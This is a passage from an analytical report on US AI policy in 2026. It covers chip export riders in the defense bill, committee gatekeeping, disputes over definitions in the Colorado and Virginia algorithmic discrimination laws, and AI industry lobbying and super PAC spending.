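In 2026, the main AI-related riders concerned chips. In July, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include that measure and two others. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarizes the three:

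| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips and their equivalents to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department make companies track the location of the advanced AI chips they export, or monitor inventories of them |
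| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips |

The measures still needed one more approval, from Tim Scott of South Carolina, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He first endorsed them on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Attachment to the defense bill had spared the three bills the wait for floor time, but they had still needed Scott's consent. That included Banks's bill, which had been in the Senate's defense bill for almost five months.

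The defense bill had not passed by December 4, when its negotiators were close to releasing the final text. Measures included in an earlier version can still be dropped from the final one. The previous year, Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill, and the final version did not include it.

When Congress attaches measures to a defense bill, it gives up a separate vote on each one. The Senate approved the fiscal 2026 defense bill by 77 to 20 in October 2025, but that vote doesn't show how many senators supported any particular rider. Members who dislike one rider also can't easily remove it from the final package without opposing the whole bill.

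Negotiating a bill as part of a larger package can also mean losing public scrutiny before the decision. The MATCH Act would at first have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machines, from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators changed that to a requirement for US permission. The softer rule may well be better, but they settled it in talks over a package of unrelated measures. Scott signed off on the riders shortly before his televised hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so Huang's answers can't have informed that decision.

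The route also favors some subjects over others. Restrictions on selling chips to China fit easily into a defense bill, but sponsors of a rule on AI in hiring or on chatbots for children would need more help from the leaders to get it in.

### What January does to the rest

Some bills have become law in the session after the election. On December 2 the president signed five, including one on a land transfer for the Shingle Springs Band of Miwok Indians, according to The White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026). Small bills can therefore still pass in December if nobody blocks them, and the bills the Science Committee has reported could in principle do the same.

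Any bills that aren't enacted will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, along with H.R. 9925 and the committee's favorable reports. If sponsors reintroduce the bills, members who have already agreed on a text can approve it faster the next time.

Most of the people who decide which bills advance will also change, because Democrats are taking over both chambers. Cruz will lose the Commerce chair, and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, would normally succeed him. She published principles for AI legislation in October, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The committee may now mark up bills that Cruz ignored and decline to hold hearings on bills he favored.

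The prospect of a new majority can slow a bill down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told the Miami Herald that a commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year for the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to use once Democrats were in control. Members who expect to write the bill themselves in a few months have less reason to compromise on someone else's. But even with a majority, they may not get the bill they want. Hickenlooper estimated that Democrats would hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

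### Deadlines and money in the states

Deadlines in state legislatures make delayed bills fail much sooner. In a session of 30 or 60 days, or one with an early crossover deadline, a chair who opposes a bill only has to wait a few weeks for it to fail.

Even narrow AI bills often stall before crossover. MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* covers targeted bills in 2025, at a point when a little more than half of the states had finished their sessions. By then, 54 of 65 bills on AI in insurance and 46 of 51 bills on software that sets rents had not left their first chamber. Some of these bills still had time to advance, so the final counts may have been slightly lower.

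The insurance bills that passed their first chamber fared well. Five of the 11 had already passed the whole legislature, and one of those was law. In Congress, too, the first stage is usually the hardest for a bill to pass.

Carryover rules soften the end-of-session deadline. Hawaii's SB 157, a bill on AI in rent setting, had passed its first chamber and stopped in the second when the legislature adjourned in 2025. Under the state's carryover rule, its sponsors did not have to get it through the first chamber again in 2026, but they still had to persuade the second.

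Many legislatures also send bills through a fiscal review. California's is the best known. In each chamber, the appropriations committee places most bills above a cost threshold ($150,000 a year in the Assembly) on its "suspense file". Twice a year, the committee goes through the whole file in one hearing, without testimony, and the chair reads out the results. Any bill it holds goes no further that year. Members don't have to explain the decision or cast a recorded vote for it.

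The Assembly Appropriations Committee held AB 331 in May 2023, after the committees responsible for its subject had approved it. The bill would have made companies assess automated tools they use for decisions such as hiring. The state's bill history records only that it was held "under submission". Cost may have been the reason, since the state needs staff to enforce a new duty, but a committee can also hold a bill this way because it is controversial.

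### Is the filter worth having?

Defenders of committee gatekeeping argue that legislators introduce far too many bills, many of them duplicates or badly drafted, and that somebody has to sort them. MultiState's figures support the point about duplicates. The 65 insurance bills came from 26 states, and the 51 rent bills came from 23. If each state needs only one law on each subject, only 40% of the insurance bills and 45% of the rent bills would have become law even if every one of those states had passed one.

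But duplication can't explain most of the stalled bills. When MultiState counted, only five of the 26 state legislatures had passed an insurance bill, and only one of the 23, Colorado's, had passed a rent bill.

The argument about drafting is weaker than it sounds, because committees repair bills at markup, and a chair who never schedules one leaves a badly drafted bill as it was. Committees do make such repairs, and the House Science Committee had eight replacement texts. But bills that get through can still be badly drafted. Colorado's rent bill passed both chambers, and the governor vetoed it partly out of concern that it would also outlaw legitimate software.

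Critics say the system lets a few members block measures that a majority supports. Cruz's objection to Blackburn's bill and the long wait for Scott show that one senator can hold up a bill. It is harder to establish whether a majority wanted those bills, because blocking a bill also prevents the vote that would show how much support it had. Cosponsor counts are only a rough measure of that support. H.R. 9925 had six sponsors at its introduction, including its lead sponsor, in a House of 435 members.

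The Science Committee's ten bills are better evidence for the critics. Members of both parties had reviewed and rewritten them, so duplication and poor drafting are not convincing reasons to keep them from a vote. They would probably have passed the House if leaders had scheduled them, although the Senate might then have ignored them. The filter is much easier to defend for the thousands of bills that never had a hearing. A chair may have passed over those bills out of sound judgment, as a favor to an opponent or for lack of time.

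## Disputes over definitions and the bills against algorithmic discrimination

Bills against algorithmic discrimination have often passed the committees that stop most AI bills but faced obstacles later. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful unequal treatment or effect that results from the use of an automated system. For example, hiring software might score older applicants lower. Legislators in Colorado and Virginia passed broad bills against it, and similar bills passed one chamber in Connecticut and California. Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill, and Colorado replaced its law before it was due to take effect.

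Much of the argument has been about definitions, because they decide which companies have to pay. The bills put duties on the developer, which builds an AI system, and on the deployer, which uses it on customers, workers or applicants. The duties begin only when the system has a large enough part in a consequential decision, meaning a decision on a matter such as a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a company was a deployer only if it used a high-risk system, and a system was high-risk only if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. Anyone who could narrow the meaning of "substantial factor" could therefore free whole industries from the act without touching its duties. (Bills on frontier models rely on a different line, usually an amount of computing power.)

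### How a few words move the line

The table compares the main definitions in Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), Virginia's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (HB 2094, 2025), and Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the 2024 act.

| Term | Colorado, 2024 | Virginia, 2025 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | The same, but only systems based on machine learning | No definition of AI; any technology that processes personal data and computes an output for use in a decision about a person |
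| High-risk system | Makes a consequential decision, or is a substantial factor in one, when deployed | "Specifically intended to autonomously" make such a decision or be a substantial factor in it | Replaced by "covered" technology, which materially influences a consequential decision |
| Consequential decision | Affects the provision, denial, cost or terms of education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services | Affects provision or denial only; adds parole and marital status, drops government services | Drops legal services; a price counts only if it is likely to limit access materially |
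| Substantial factor | Assists in the decision and could alter its outcome | Must be the "principal basis" of the decision | Replaced by "materially influence": more than a minimal factor, and it affects the outcome |
| Deployer | A business in the state that uses a high-risk system | The same, if it uses the system to make a consequential decision | A business in the state that uses covered technology |

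Virginia's legislators borrowed heavily from Colorado's 2024 act, so most of the differences between the two are deliberate edits. For example, Virginia's bill omitted the phrase "cost or terms" from its definition of a consequential decision. If a landlord's software quoted some tenants a much higher rent than others, that was a consequential decision in Colorado because it affected the cost of housing. Under Virginia's bill, the landlord could have charged the quoted rent unless it was so high that it amounted to a refusal. The omission would also have excluded the pricing of loans and insurance.

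Both states also listed everyday tools that do not count as high-risk, including databases, spreadsheets and chatbots that answer questions under a suitable use policy. In Colorado, a listed tool lost its exemption if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Virginia's list had no such condition, so software companies would have had a good reason to describe a product as a database.

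Adding the word "learning" to make the phrase "machine learning-based system" would also have excluded software that follows rules written by hand, such as a program that rejects every borrower below a fixed income. It is debatable whether such a program "infers" anything, as Colorado's 2024 wording required, but it clearly counts under Colorado's 2026 law. That law has the broadest definition of technology of the three, although The Center Square's report on its signing called it "business-backed" (*Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*, The Center Square, 2026).

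Some of Virginia's additions would have done little. The bill listed parole and probation among its consequential decisions, but government bodies make those decisions, and its definition of a "person" left out governments.

Legislators also exempted specific industries. In its *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024), Hall & Evans, a law firm that lobbied on Colorado's first act, credits itself and other insurance lobbyists with "exempting most of the insurance industry". Insurers already had to follow a 2021 state law on their use of consumer data and algorithms. The 2026 law treats insurers subject to those rules as compliant in their insurance business, and it exempts most health care providers from its main duties. The health care exemption doesn't extend to employment, so a hospital has far more duties when it uses software to choose between nurses applying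 for a job than when it uses software to make decisions about patients.

### One job and 400 applicants

Suppose a company gets 400 applications for one job and ranks them with AI software it bought. A recruiter reads the top 20 and hires one person. A human makes the final choice, but nobody reads the other 380 applications.

Colorado's 2024 act covered this company because the ranking assists in the decision and can change who gets the job, even with a recruiter involved.

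Virginia's bill probably did not cover this case. Its "principal basis" test required a decision without human review or without "meaningful consideration by a human". The recruiter did consider 20 applications, but if each rejection is a separate decision, the software's ranking was the only basis for 380 of them. The company would still have had two other defenses. The bill excluded systems that perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment, which fairly describes ranking applications before somebody reads them. It also excluded people acting in an "employment context" from its definition of a consumer. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* concludes that the bill would not apply to residents acting in that context. That reading seems to conflict with the bill's own list of consequential decisions, which included access to employment,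 and a court might have had to resolve the conflict.

BSA, a software trade group, proposed a different way to narrow Colorado's act. Its marked-up copy of the act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), limits "high-risk" to systems designed or modified for "making" a consequential decision and deletes "assists in making" from the definition of a substantial factor. A seller of ranking software could then argue that its product only ranks candidates and the recruiter decides. A general-purpose chatbot would fall further outside the definition, even if a manager used it to reject people. Colorado never adopted this wording.

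The state's 2026 law covers the company again, and more explicitly. Its definition of "materially influence" mentions ranking, and its definition of a consumer includes job applicants who live in Colorado.

| Bill or proposal | Does it cover the company? | What the company would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Yes | Reasonable care against discrimination, a risk-management program, yearly assessments, notices, reasons for rejection, correction of data and appeals |
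| BSA's rewording | Probably not | Probably nothing |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Probably not | Probably nothing |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Notices, an explanation after a rejection, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable, and records kept for three years |

The 2026 law can still be expensive for a company it covers. The company would owe explanations to 399 rejected applicants within 30 days, if all of them live in Colorado. Using invented figures, if one in ten asked for a human review and each review took 15 minutes, that would add about ten hours of work for a single job opening. Sending the explanations should cost little, because software can do it. The yearly assessments and the risk program in the 2024 act would have been harder to automate.

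The 2026 law is less clear if the manager pastes the applications into an ordinary chatbot. The law exempts a chatbot if nobody has marketed, configured or "intended" it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids that use. The chatbot's developer may satisfy both conditions, but the manager intends to use it for hiring. Under the 2024 act, the chatbot lost its exemption once it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the developer's policy would not have protected the employer.

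### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's act grew out of bills in several states. *The Colorado AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that legislators had combined these bills in Connecticut's SB 2. Connecticut's bill failed in 2024, the same year Colorado's passed.

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026 (Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*). Legislators' main attempt to revise it in 2025, SB 25-318, would have eased some duties and added others. It failed under pressure from the technology industry, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026). A special session that August delayed the law until June 30, 2026.

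In October 2025 Polis convened a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. The group unanimously backed a replacement the following March. Sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, with less than two weeks of the session left. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14.

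The speed is unusual for an AI bill, and the 2024 act's approaching effective date probably explains some of it. Inaction usually helps a bill's opponents, but here it would have let the 2024 act take effect, so companies that disliked the act had a reason to help pass a different bill.

A federal lawsuit reduced that pressure on companies but increased it on the act's supporters, who could have ended up with no law. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reported that a court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the old act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

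The replacement applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) lists among the main changes. It also omits the old act's bias audits and a diversity provision that the US Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Companies remain liable for discrimination under other laws.

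### Virginia, Connecticut, Texas and California

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 on February 20, 2025. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) described the bill as having "more industry-friendly, limiting language" than Colorado's act. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24. The objections in his veto message did not depend on how the bill defined its terms. He argued that it would cost the state jobs and investment, and that existing laws on matters such as discrimination and privacy already protected consumers. He also thought that its framework was too rigid for a fast-changing industry and would most burden small firms and startups without large compliance departments.

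Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on the bill. Much the same happened in 2025, although the Senate had passed a milder version.

Connecticut has passed laws narrower than SB 2 on parts of the subject. In 2025, SB 1295 amended the rules on automated decisions in the state's existing privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Brennen mentions limits on AI-driven pricing and protection for whistleblowers at frontier model developers in the state's 2026 legislation.

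Texas enacted HB 149 in 2025 after legislators removed most of the requirements it would have placed on companies. According to MultiState, the final version applied many of the original private-sector mandates only to government but kept some transparency duties for private deployers. The law bans the use of AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect is not enough by itself to prove intent. If the company with 400 applicants used software that accidentally ranked older people lower, it would not violate that ban, whereas Colorado's 2024 act would have required it to take reasonable care to prevent that outcome.

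In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has written three versions of a bill against algorithmic discrimination. The Assembly's appropriations committee blocked the first, AB 331, in 2023. The Assembly passed the second, AB 2930, in 2024, and senators narrowed it to employment, but the session ended without a final vote on it. The third, AB 1018, passed the Assembly in June 2025 but stalled in the Senate that September and was carried over to 2026. Bills from that session that had not passed by August 31, 2026, lapsed. Meanwhile, the state's privacy agency advanced part of the policy without a new bill by writing rules on automated decisions under an existing law.

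Legislators in other states have moved away from broad bills. The Future of Privacy Forum found that no state passed a law in 2025 as broad as Colorado's, and Brennen described a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination by July 2026. Proposals for some individual rights have lasted longer. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that, early in the 2026 sessions, legislators in at least eight states had proposed a right to appeal automated decisions.

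### What each side wants

Civil rights and labor groups argue that applicants can't challenge discrimination they can't detect. An applicant who gets a rejection email doesn't know whether software ranked the applications, let alone whether it ranked older people lower. The groups therefore want companies to test for bias before anyone is harmed.

Youngkin's reply, that discrimination is already illegal, is correct but doesn't fully answer this. Finding the problem requires comparing rejection rates across groups, and usually only the employer or the software company has the data. The notices in Colorado's 2026 law are a partial remedy. Applicants will learn from them that software influenced the decision, but not how it treats older people as a group.

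Enforcement is another weakness. Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 law's notice and review duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action, if a fix is possible. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

Even so, these groups did not all reject the compromise. The ACLU of Colorado and a disability rights coalition testified for SB 26-189, while a communications workers' union, a local labor council and Consumer Reports asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce also wanted amendments. The summary lists no opposing witnesses, but it records only positions, not the changes each group wanted.

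Small businesses object that they must answer for the actions of AI software they buy but cannot inspect. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) complained that Colorado's 2024 act imposed "heavy disclosure and obligation requirements" and gave businesses no chance to correct a violation. Unlike the state's privacy law, the act applied to companies regardless of how many consumers they dealt with, as Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024) pointed out.

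The act did exempt deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program and yearly assessments if they met several conditions, including not training the system on their own data. They still had to take reasonable care and notify applicants. A complete exemption would save them money, but people who apply to small employers would lose the protection, even though the software may be the same product that a large employer uses. The complaint about correcting violations was easier to resolve, and legislators did so with the 60-day period.

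Developers say they can't control what customers do with a general-purpose tool. BSA's proposed text would have made each company responsible only for the risk it introduced and removed the duty to tell the attorney general about known risks of discrimination. The usual reply is that the developer, unlike the customer, knows how the system was trained and tested. Many developers would state a narrow purpose for their systems if that were enough to escape responsibility.

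Colorado's 2026 law divides liability for discrimination between an AI developer and its customer according to each company's share of the fault. The developer is liable only if the customer used the product in a way that the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The law also voids contract terms that make one company cover the cost of the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large software company could have used its standard contract to pass the liability back to a small employer. Because of this change, Holland & Knight (2026) called for an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors.

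### Would other wording have settled it?

These bills failed even after legislators narrowed their definitions, which suggests that the dispute was not mainly about wording. Virginia's legislators kept the duty of care, the risk program and the impact assessments but applied them to far fewer systems, and Youngkin still vetoed the bill over its cost and burden. California's senators limited AB 2930 to employment, but it stalled anyway.

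In 2026, Colorado's legislators kept a broad definition that still covers recruiters' ranking software, but removed the most expensive duties. Only seven members across both chambers voted against the bill on final passage. Texas also enacted its bill after removing most duties on companies. These cases suggest that cost and liability mattered more than definitions.

Four bills are a small sample, and other factors could have affected each outcome. Youngkin might have vetoed any AI bill that put new duties on business, however narrow. Colorado's legislature voted under pressure from a deadline and a lawsuit. Narrower wording can also lose the support of people who want stronger protections. In its *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC opposed Virginia's bill unless legislators amended it.

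Exemptions settled the dispute for some industries. Insurers got theirs in 2024, and the Colorado Hospital Association testified in favor of the 2026 bill, which exempts most of what its members do with patients. These industries could point to existing regulators and rules. An ordinary employer or software startup has no comparable agency, so exempting it would leave a gap in oversight.

Unclear wording also imposes its own costs, since a company that can't tell whether a law applies to it has to pay a lawyer or comply just in case. But the parties in Colorado accepted some of that uncertainty once the duties were lighter. They left "materially influence", the phrase that determines who is covered, partly unsettled and allowed the attorney general to clarify it later with rules and examples.

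## Lobbying, campaign money and what they change

Insurance lobbyists say they won an exemption from Colorado's 2024 AI act for most of their industry. Lobbying means contacting legislators or officials to influence what they decide. AI companies lobby heavily, as do unions, hospitals and civil rights groups. Lobbying clearly changes the text of some bills, but it is much harder to establish whether it explains why most AI bills stall. The best general research suggests that money matters less than people assume.

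### From meetings to campaign ads

A company's lobbyists usually start with the sponsor's staff, often before the sponsor introduces the bill. The staff may cover several subjects and know little about how the software works, so they want to hear from people who build it. When the bill reaches a committee, the company can testify at the hearing, and its lobbyists visit the members who will vote.

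A finished amendment is the most useful thing a lobbyist can bring to those visits, because staff can copy it straight into the bill, whereas a general complaint leaves them to do the drafting. BSA's marked-up copy of Colorado's act was one such amendment.

Trade associations do much of the lobbying. They can follow bills in many states at once, and they let a company oppose a popular bill without using its own name.

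Companies also warn that they will leave a state or build their next office elsewhere. Governor Youngkin gave lost jobs and investment as a reason for his veto in Virginia. The threat to leave is often weaker than it sounds, because many AI bills cover any company that does business in the state. A developer that moved its headquarters would still have to comply unless it also gave up its customers there. The threat to build elsewhere is more credible, and a governor has no good way to check it.

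The last channel is elections. A super PAC is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as the model for the AI groups. Fairshake built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and gave money to allies in both parties. If this works, much of the effect comes from fear. A legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target, and because the group spends nothing in that case, its spending reports don't show the effect.

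All of these methods are better suited to stopping a bill than to passing one, because opponents need to win at only one step while supporters have to win at all of them. Suppose a hypothetical bill has an 80% chance at each of the six steps from introduction to signature. Its chance of becoming law is then 26%. If supporters win over one committee completely, the chance at that step rises to 100% and the total to 33%. If opponents instead find one sympathetic chair and cut the chance at that step to 40%, the total falls to 13%. Opponents can also choose which step to target, and one chair or one objecting senator is sometimes enough to stop a bill.

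### What companies spend in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

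Older technology companies have larger budgets. Meta spent more than any other Big Tech company that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times story. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* cover larger groups or business associations.

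| Who | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined | July to September 2026 | $7.5 million | POGO |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Google | January to June 2026 | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June 2026 | About $5 million | Digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
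| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
| Eleven technology and AI companies with their trade associations | January to March 2026 | $20 million | Issue One |
| US Chamber of Commerce | October to December 2025 | $17.96 million | Legis1 |

These sums appear to be whole federal lobbying budgets, so adding them up would not show how much was spent on AI lobbying. Meta, for instance, also has to deal with bills on privacy and child safety. The problem is worse for organizations outside the technology industry. Legis1 also lists the National Association of Realtors, at $15.85 million for one quarter, because AI bills could affect housing. Most of that money presumably went to other subjects.

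In another respect, the figures are too low because they leave out lobbying in the states, where legislators pass far more AI laws than Congress does. A company's total also doesn't show whether it wanted a particular bill to pass or fail.

These amounts are small for the companies. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company spent about 0.02% of that on federal lobbying over the same months. Lobbying this cheap can be worth the money even if it rarely changes a law.

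### The campaign groups of 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). That was a record for the industry but only about 2% of all outside spending on congressional races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts at $3.69 billion. Most of the AI money came from two networks with opposing goals.

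Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The group launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation, apparently a second one, after OpenAI employees objected. A spokesman for Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted giving.

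Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Smaller groups joined the same side. The Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists, spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together, a new group, announced $4 million in spending.

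Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported that both camps also put money into state elections. State legislators are an obvious target for the industry's side, which Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes as aiming to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who was no friendlier to the industry. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

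The table adds some of the closer November races. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The two sources' counts sometimes differ slightly. Some of the money went to candidates' primary campaigns.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | $8.1 million against Bores (D) | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
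| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with an allied group | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | – | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
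| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |

Each network got the result it wanted in two of its five races. That fits poorly with the claim in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) that industry groups failed while safety groups "won big". Party explains the November results better than network spending does. Democrats ran in six of the seven November races and won all six, whichever network had spent money there.

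In a New York Times/Siena poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote. This is consistent with the exit polls in which more than half called AI a crucial or major factor, since a voter can care about AI and still rank another issue first.

A win rate across every race would be even less informative. Fairshake could advertise a success rate of about 92% because it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, though it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, where its spending totaled about $10 million, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It even spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a cosponsor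 of the AI Kill Switch Act. Spending on safe seats changes few results, though it may make the winners more willing to take a meeting.

Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry money less, and AI companies to tone down their opposition to regulation. Both predictions are plausible, but Hashim made them the morning after the election. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million, and a state legislator with a small campaign budget might mainly notice that Bores lost.

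### What the general research found

The best general evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner, Beth Leech and three other political scientists. They picked 98 federal issues at random, which matters because famous fights tend to be unusual. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides between 1999 and 2002 and went through 20,000 lobbying reports. They also collected data on each interest group, such as its number of lobbyists and its campaign contributions. Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, a university magazine, that the data covered 2,221 "major players" and that the team followed the issues for four years to see who won.

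Most issues had two sides, one that wanted a particular change and one that defended existing policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy at all. Earlier research had been less clear, with studies of campaign contributions finding an influence on policy about half the time, according to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*.

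Money could matter more than the 5% suggests, partly because the groups with the most money may have won years earlier, so that existing policy already suits them. If they only have to defend that policy, they can spend little. The researchers found that defenders lobbied far less than challengers and mostly attacked the other side's proposal. A rich group that spends little and wins weakens the correlation between spending and success, even if its power is the reason nothing changed.

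Money also affects which issues come up. The Cato Institute's review of the book accepts that resources had little relation to outcomes, but notes that they do get groups into the policy debate, while issues that concern the poor hardly reach the agenda. A study limited to issues that already have lobbyists would miss this effect.

Finally, a 60% failure rate leaves a 40% success rate, which is an excellent record in a city where it is hard to get anything done, according to an article from the Progressive Policy Institute. The article argues that important issues stall because they tend to have forces on both sides, which block each other for years until policy suddenly moves. Groups with the patience and money to stay involved are then in the best position.

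The book remains valuable because few studies match its design. In a later conference paper, Leech and Pfaff describe it as the largest study of its kind and the only one with randomly selected issues. But it covers Congress and federal agencies some years before super PACs existed, and AI is a new subject. Established industries may have helped write the policies they now defend. AI developers also benefit from inaction, but they started with a status quo that contained few rules written for them, mostly because nobody had needed any yet.

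### Studies of AI policy, and why correlations mislead

There is less research on AI lobbying. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture its regulators. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These interviews help identify where to look for industry influence, but they are evidence of what experts believe, not of whether lobbying changed the outcome of any bill.

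In The Intercept, Sledge combined federal campaign finance records with independent ratings of how close each race was. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, $21.3 million of it into the Bores race. Connecting this spending to the fate of bills would require following what the winners then did in office.

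Comparing heavily lobbied bills with lightly lobbied ones would be misleading, because companies don't bother to lobby on bills that are unlikely to pass. Suppose that legislators introduce 100 AI bills, and that without lobbying 20 of them would each have a 60% chance of passing and the other 80 a 5% chance. If companies lobby against only those 20 and cut their chance to 30%, the lobbied bills are still six times as likely to pass as the others, even though lobbying halved their chance.

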